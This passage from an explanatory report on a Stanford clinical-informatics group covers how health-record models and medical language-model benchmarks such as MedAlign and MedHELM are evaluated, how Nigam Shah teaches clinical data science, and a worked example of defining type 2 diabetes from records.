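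Guo and the senior author, Lillian Sung, work at SickKids, but Fries, Steinberg, Fleming and Shah also co-wrote the study. It is therefore good evidence that the model can be moved to another hospital, but weaker evidence that a hospital could do this without help from the model's developers. The study used only past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions.

### Use by other teams, and an objection

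Researchers who did not help make EHRSHOT have used its patients and tasks to test a different kind of model from the group's own. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) started from the public EHRSHOT code and kept the 15 tasks, but used general-purpose language models to turn patient records into representations. Its researchers also published their additions to the code. *EHR-R1* (2025), which presents a language model for analysing health records, also tested its model on EHRSHOT. It used the descriptions supplied with the data to turn medical codes into ordinary words, which a language model can read more easily.

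Other researchers doubt that pretraining on records is worthwhile. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Representation Learning for Clinical Prediction*, argue that a network trained to predict everything in a record wastes capacity on details irrelevant to the outcome. They instead train directly on the outcome and add a term that rewards the network for separating patients who had it from those who did not. On tasks including death in hospital and readmission, their method reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.851 for a model pretrained to predict the next event. Direct training without the added term reached 0.859.

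This is a reasonable challenge to CLMBR's approach, but not yet a strong one to MOTOR, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. In describing the experiment, they also don't name the databases or say how many patients they used for pretraining. The number of patients matters because MOTOR's performance fell quickly when Steinberg and colleagues pretrained it on fewer.

Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to cases where good labels are available, and in those cases the Stanford results partly support them. On EHRSHOT, a simple model based on code counts beat the pretrained model at predicting new diagnoses once there were enough examples. In the MOTOR study, pretraining raised the score for heart attacks only from 0.821 to 0.831 in the large claims database, but from 0.795 to 0.887 in the smaller Stanford database. Pretraining therefore seems most useful for rare outcomes and smaller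 hospitals, and a hospital with plenty of labelled cases should try a simple model first.

### Testing language models on hospital work

By 2023, developers were also offering hospitals models that read and write text. In *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 84 models built for medical records. Fifty worked with text and 34 with patient timelines. The review was the largest of its kind they knew of, though their search was not systematic.

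They complained that developers tested what was easy to score. In a typical test, a model picked out the names of drugs or diseases in a set of notes, which does little to help a hospital decide whether to install the model. About half of the text models had not been tested on real clinical notes in their original evaluations. The developers of timeline models each chose their own tasks, and even "death" or "long stay" could be defined differently from paper to paper. Most studies reported accuracy, but few measured whether a model saved money or made new applications easier to build.

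The review proposed measures closer to a hospital's needs, such as hours of labelling saved or accuracy among the few patients whom nurses have time to see. The second measure, like Callahan's simulations, takes limited staffing into account.

For *MedAlign*, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) asked 15 Stanford clinicians to imagine an assistant that could read a patient's record, and to write instructions for it that would make their work easier. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 983 instructions. Two thirds were requests to find or summarise something, such as the latest annual check-up. Others were requests for a care plan, a risk score or possible diagnoses.

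The clinicians wrote these instructions without looking at a particular patient. This protected privacy, but the team then had to find suitable records. A search program proposed five records for each general instruction, and at least one was relevant 74% of the time. Clinicians then wrote reference answers to 303 instructions, usually ones submitted by a colleague in the same specialty. They also judged and ranked the answers of six language models.

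The best version of GPT-4 got 35% of its answers wrong, and the weakest model got 68% wrong. One cause of error was that more than 80% of the records were too long for even GPT-4 to process at once. When the team cut GPT-4's input limit from about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,000, the share of correct answers fell from 60% to 52%. The method has held up better than these scores, which are now out of date, but it is expensive because clinicians have to read each new model's answers.

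### MedHELM

In *MedHELM* (2025), Bedi, Cui and many colleagues, including Wornow, Fries and Shah, tried to cover far more of a hospital's work and to automate the scoring. The project adapts HELM, another Stanford center's general test of language models. Stanford HAI lists Stanford Health Care and Microsoft among MedHELM's builders. With help from 29 clinicians, the team listed 121 tasks, from suggesting diagnoses to scheduling staff, and found or built benchmarks for every broad area on the list.

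The version published in *Nature Medicine*, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), has 37 benchmarks and compares nine models. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did best, each winning 66% of its comparisons with other models. Most models were good at writing notes and explaining things to patients. They did worse at administrative work and poorly at calculating medical scores and assigning billing codes. Models that did well on general tests did not always do well on medical ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked in the 86th percentile on the general tests but the 44th on the medical ones.

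All nine models are now old, and the public leaderboard includes newer ones. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5 led with a win rate of 0.703, just ahead of o4-mini at 0.697, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026). A model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with, so a hospital cannot use it to learn how often GPT-5 is right.

A "jury" of three language models scores tasks with free-text answers. To check the jury, clinicians rated 56 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with one another, 0.43. The team took this as support for the jury, but the evidence is weak. Bedi and colleagues gave an uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury's figure, and on notes of patient visits the jury agreed with clinicians less (0.31) than the clinicians agreed with one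 another (0.46). A hospital choosing a model to write notes would still need its own doctors to check a sample.

Fourteen of the benchmarks are private, to protect patients and keep the questions out of models' training data. Outside developers can submit a model, but the MedHELM team has to run those tests.

There are some signs of outside interest in MedHELM. The drug company Roche posed the forecasting question that recorded the February ranking, asking who would lead the table at the end of May. *Medmarks* (2026), another suite of medical tests, cites MedHELM. These examples show that people know about the benchmark, but not that a hospital has used it to choose a model.

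Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, have made a similar criticism of medical exams using their own benchmark, BRIDGE, which draws on text from health records, case reports and patient consultations. Top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but the best result on BRIDGE was 44.8%, according to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026). This supports the case for testing models on real clinical work, whether or not the Boston team took the idea from Stanford.

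## Teaching: the Stanford course and the online program

Someone who downloads one of the group's models still has to decide what question to answer with the records, which patients to include and whether to believe the result. Shah teaches these skills in a graduate course at Stanford and, more briefly, in an online program that anyone can join. The online program reaches far more people but is much less demanding.

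### The course at Stanford

Shah's course was formerly called Data Driven Medicine (BIOMEDIN 215). It won him a Stanford teaching award, according to Stanford Medicine's *Nigam Shah, MBBS, PhD*. The course is now called Data Science for Medicine (BMDS 215), and Shah Lab's *BMDS 215* (2026) lists Shah and four others as the teaching team for autumn 2026.

An undated syllabus, Stanford University's *Welcome to BIOMEDIN 215*, gives the fullest description of the course. By the end, students should be able to match research questions to study designs and know what each source of health data is good for. They should also be able to turn raw records into a dataset ready for analysis, choose and run a suitable analysis, and judge other people's research. The 2026 aims are almost the same, though students can now use Python instead of R, the programming language the older syllabus required.

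Students need introductory courses in programming and statistics, plus high school biology. A background in machine learning is useful but optional, because the course focuses on applying methods properly and interpreting the results.

Six homework assignments make up 60% of the grade. Four of them use MIMIC, a public database of Boston hospital patients, which students can open only after signing a legal agreement. Students may work in pairs, but each must run the code and write up the results separately. Preparing the data is a large part of the work. The current version, MIMIC-IV, combines tables, doctors' notes, images and bedside-monitor signals. According to *A Multimodal Data Processing Pipeline for MIMIC-IV Dataset* (Adiba, Danduri and colleagues, 2026), researchers need "extensive manual effort" to clean and align them. Doing some of this work shows students how many decisions they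 must make before they get a first result. However, MIMIC gives them little practice with records of ordinary clinic visits over many years.

A class session on Stanford's own records, worth 10%, partly makes up for this. Students log in to a secure computing system, write short queries and use ATLAS to define groups of patients. ATLAS is a tool from OHDSI, an international network of researchers who analyse health records in a common format. The session trains students to turn a phrase such as "patients with diabetes" into instructions a computer can follow.

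For another 20% of the grade, students review a paper as if for a journal. They recommend acceptance, revision or rejection and explain why. This trains them to spot problems such as a poorly chosen comparison group or an unreliable outcome. It may be the most widely useful exercise, since most people who work in hospitals read more studies than they carry out. Participation makes up the last 10%.

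Two of Shah's colleagues have taught in the course. Stanford University's *BMDS 215*, an undated GitHub page for course materials, lists Callahan and Shah as the instructors, though Callahan is not on the 2026 team. Fries gave a guest lecture on deep learning in December 2023 and has lectured in other Stanford courses on foundation models and scientific writing.

Shah also teaches in Stanford's master's program in clinical informatics management, though Stanford Medicine lists the course without a title. A Stanford seminar schedule includes a talk by Shah and Nikesh Kotecha on how to find good problems to solve with informatics.

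Under the older syllabus, part-time students and people not taking a degree could watch the graduate course's lectures online and do all the homework. This could have taken the methods straight into companies and hospitals, but the syllabus gives no numbers for these students.

### From a timeline to a table

Shah's online course, *Introduction to Clinical Data*, teaches beginners some of the same material in about 12 hours. Its method has four steps, according to *C2 Clinical Data*, a learner's published notes. The analyst asks a question, finds suitable data, extracts and transforms the data, and analyses them, returning to an earlier step if necessary.

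Most of the course concerns the third step. *[ToC] Course 2*, the same learner's list of lessons, has seven subject modules, four of which cover time, building datasets, handling text and images, and phenotype definitions. This work is necessary because most statistical methods require a table with a fixed set of columns, whereas timelines differ in length and content. MOTOR avoids the problem by taking the timeline itself as input, but most analysts still need the table.

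Each row usually represents one patient, but in a study of drugs that doctors prescribe for unapproved uses, a row could represent one drug paired with one disease.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people with high blood pressure have more heart attacks over the next five years if they also have type 2 diabetes. For the invented patient from the start of this report, the researcher picks the date 1 March 2016. Events before that date describe the patient, and events after it provide the outcome.

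| Column | This patient's row |
|---|---|
| Age | About 58 |
| Diagnosis of high blood pressure | Yes |
| Diagnosis of diabetes | No |
| Latest HbA1c | 7.4% |
| Prescription for a diabetes drug | Yes |
| Doctor's note mentions smoking | Yes |
| Heart attack in the next five years | Yes |

For each column, the researcher chooses what to keep, such as the latest test result, the highest, the average or the number of tests. Researchers commonly divide the timeline into intervals and summarise each one separately. The right interval depends on what they are measuring. *[Summary] Module3*, the learner's notes on time, gives the example of HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over months, so a single value may be enough, whereas variations in heart rate may need measuring in milliseconds.

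The table also loses information, since this row records a high blood test and a prescription but not which came first. Ding, Simpson, Pfohl and colleagues (2019) ran into this limit in *The Effectiveness of Multitask Learning for Phenotyping with Electronic Health Records Data*, a paper from Shah's group. They reduced the records of 1.2 million Stanford patients to 29,102 features, most of which showed only whether a code had ever appeared, and trained models to find patients with four conditions. The rules defining those conditions sometimes depended on order, such as a drug followed by a diagnosis, so no model trained on that table could reproduce them perfectly. A researcher who knows that order matters can add a column for it.

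### Deciding who has type 2 diabetes

The table has no column yet for type 2 diabetes itself, and a phenotype definition has to fill it. Doctors reading each patient's chart remain the standard for accuracy, but this is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use rules. A Cleveland Clinic study, *Antidiabetic treatment patterns and specialty care utilization*, adapted a widely used rule from eMERGE, a US research network. It excludes anyone with a diagnosis code for type 1 diabetes. Among the rest, a patient has type 2 diabetes if the record contains any of these combinations:

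- a type 2 diagnosis code and a type 2 drug
- a type 2 diagnosis code and an abnormal blood sugar result
- two entries of a type 2 diagnosis code and an outpatient prescription for insulin
- a type 2 drug and an abnormal blood sugar result
- insulin after an earlier type 2 drug

An abnormal result means an HbA1c of at least 6.5%, a fasting blood sugar of at least 126 mg/dL, or a blood sugar of at least 200 mg/dL at any other time.

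The invented patient has no diagnosis code but meets the rule because the record shows both a drug and an abnormal result. For the study, the date of onset is July 2014, when the metformin prescription followed the blood test. A definition based only on diagnosis codes would miss this patient. Such definitions are common in studies of health records, according to *Phenotype Phebruary Day 1*, an OHDSI forum post that compares three diabetes definitions.

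Small changes in the data can reverse the answer:

| Data available on 1 March 2016 | HbA1c | Diabetes drug | Type 2 diabetes under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record so far | 7.4% | Metformin | Yes |
| The whole record, but another clinic did the blood test | Missing | Metformin | No |
| Only the previous 12 months | Missing | None | No |

The patient's health is the same in all three cases. When the test is missing, metformin alone does not satisfy the rule, which is sensible because doctors also prescribe the drug for other conditions. With a 12-month window, the researcher loses both the test and the prescription. A real patient on metformin would probably have repeat prescriptions, but those might also come from another clinic.

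A window can also be too long. Suppose the researcher lets the rule use all entries up to 2020. Some patients first learn they have diabetes when they arrive at the hospital with a heart attack. The rule would count them as having known diabetes in 2016, while people with undiagnosed diabetes and no heart attack would stay in the other group. Diabetes would look more dangerous than it is. The researcher therefore has to fix the date first and use only earlier entries to describe the patient.

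Filling in missing values can also introduce errors. A simple method is to insert the average from other patients, but doctors mostly order an HbA1c when they suspect diabetes, so the average would be too high for many people who never had the test. *[Summary] Module4*, the learner's notes on building datasets, recommends estimating a missing value from the same patient's other results where possible, and dropping a column if most patients lack it. It can also help to record whether a doctor ordered the test, since an order is a sign of concern even without a result.

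Wang, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Diverse Data Sources on Computational Phenotyping*, measured how often missing records change whether the eMERGE rule identifies a patient as having type 2 diabetes. They applied the rule to Mayo Clinic patients, first with Mayo's records alone and then with records from other providers in the region added. The combined records produced 5,215 cases. Mayo's records alone missed 733 of them, or 14%, and 532 of these patients had no abnormal laboratory result at Mayo. Mayo's records also produced 368 false cases, mostly because the type 1 diagnosis that would have excluded the patient was in another provider's files. Even with the combined records, only 41 of the 50 cases the team checked by hand were correct.

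The choice of rule matters at least as much. In *Assessing the Effect of Electronic Health Record Data Quality on Identifying Patients*, Sood (2024) applied five definitions of type 2 diabetes to about 208,000 Johns Hopkins patients whose records showed some sign of diabetes. About 160,000 of them met at least one definition, but only 47,326 met all five. The study had no confirmed diagnoses to compare with, so we can't tell from it which definition was best.

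The best definition also depends on its purpose. Stanford University's *Type 1 and type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, an entry in a public library of definitions, is designed to reduce false positives, even if it misses some cases. This suits a study that needs patients who almost certainly have the disease, but it would be less suitable for a hospital that wanted to offer help to everyone with diabetes.

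### The online program

The AI in Healthcare program opened in August 2020 with Shah as faculty director. Stanford Center for Health Education (2020) said it was for healthcare providers, technology professionals and computer scientists. The program had four courses, on the US healthcare system, clinical data, machine learning and the evaluation of AI applications. Stanford later added a capstone, a final project that draws on all four.

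The capstone follows a patient who develops respiratory symptoms and sees a primary care doctor because of concerns about Covid-19. Learners work with health records and medical images from a dataset Stanford made for the program, and build models that sort patients by risk. According to Coursera's *AI in Healthcare Capstone*, they examine how their choices of features, data types and timeline change the care the model would recommend. This extends the lesson of the diabetes example to decisions about treatment.

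Shah teaches the clinical data course with Steven Bagley and David Magnus. Tina Hernandez-Boussard and Mildred Cho teach the evaluation course, according to Stanford University's *Evaluations of AI Applications in Healthcare*. The course covers fairness, how AI fits into clinical work, and what standard performance measures leave out, so it is the closest of the five courses to Pfohl's and Callahan's research. Stanford Online's *AI in Healthcare Capstone* lists Matthew Lungren, Shah and Serena Yeung among its five instructors. Lungren and Yeung probably also teach the machine learning course.

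None of the six trainees and colleagues this report follows is a named instructor. But Lungren and Yeung have worked with some of them, and co-wrote a paper with Fries, Steinberg and Shah on a dataset about blood clots in the lungs. The program therefore spreads the approach of other Stanford faculty as well as Shah's.

### What the enrolment figures mean

Stanford Online lists 100,338 enrolled learners for the program, *AI in Healthcare Specialization*, and 46,234 for Shah's course, *Introduction to Clinical Data*. The capstone has 27,417. These figures overlap because anyone who joins a course also joins the program.

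Enrollment figures include people who give up after the first video, and neither Stanford nor Coursera, which hosts the program, gives completion figures on the course pages. At most about 27,000 people, or 27% of those in the program, can have finished all five courses, because finishing requires enrolling in the capstone. The real number is probably much lower. Some people may also have finished the original four courses before the capstone existed.

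About 75% of the ratings for the clinical data course were five stars, and another 18% were four. But there were only 519 ratings, about one for every 90 people enrolled, and people who drop out early may be less likely to leave one.

In the written comments in Coursera's *Learner Reviews & Feedback for Introduction to Clinical Data by Stanford University*, several people praise the clear organisation, and one found the lessons on clinical text and phenotype definitions the most useful. Someone who worked in technology outside healthcare found the course a helpful introduction. Others complain that the tests covered topics missing from the lessons, that one presenter spoke too fast, and that the material was too basic. Some learners found the very short videos easy to follow, while others found them too thin to teach much. One person who took the capstone in 2024 reported wrong answers in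 the quizzes and faults in the peer-marking system.

None of this shows whether learners did their jobs differently afterwards. The course pages quote someone who used new skills in a project at work, but the quote is a general advertisement for Coursera and names no course. No published study appears to have followed the program's learners into hospitals or companies, or compared their work with that of people who had not taken it. A useful test would be to give both groups a flawed paper to referee, as Shah does at Stanford, and count the errors each group finds.

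The learner worked through the clinical data course lesson by lesson and posted notes online that present its four-step method in a form others can use. The notes are a small piece of direct evidence that at least one person outside the classroom has learned the method well enough to explain it, though they don't include a study that applies it.
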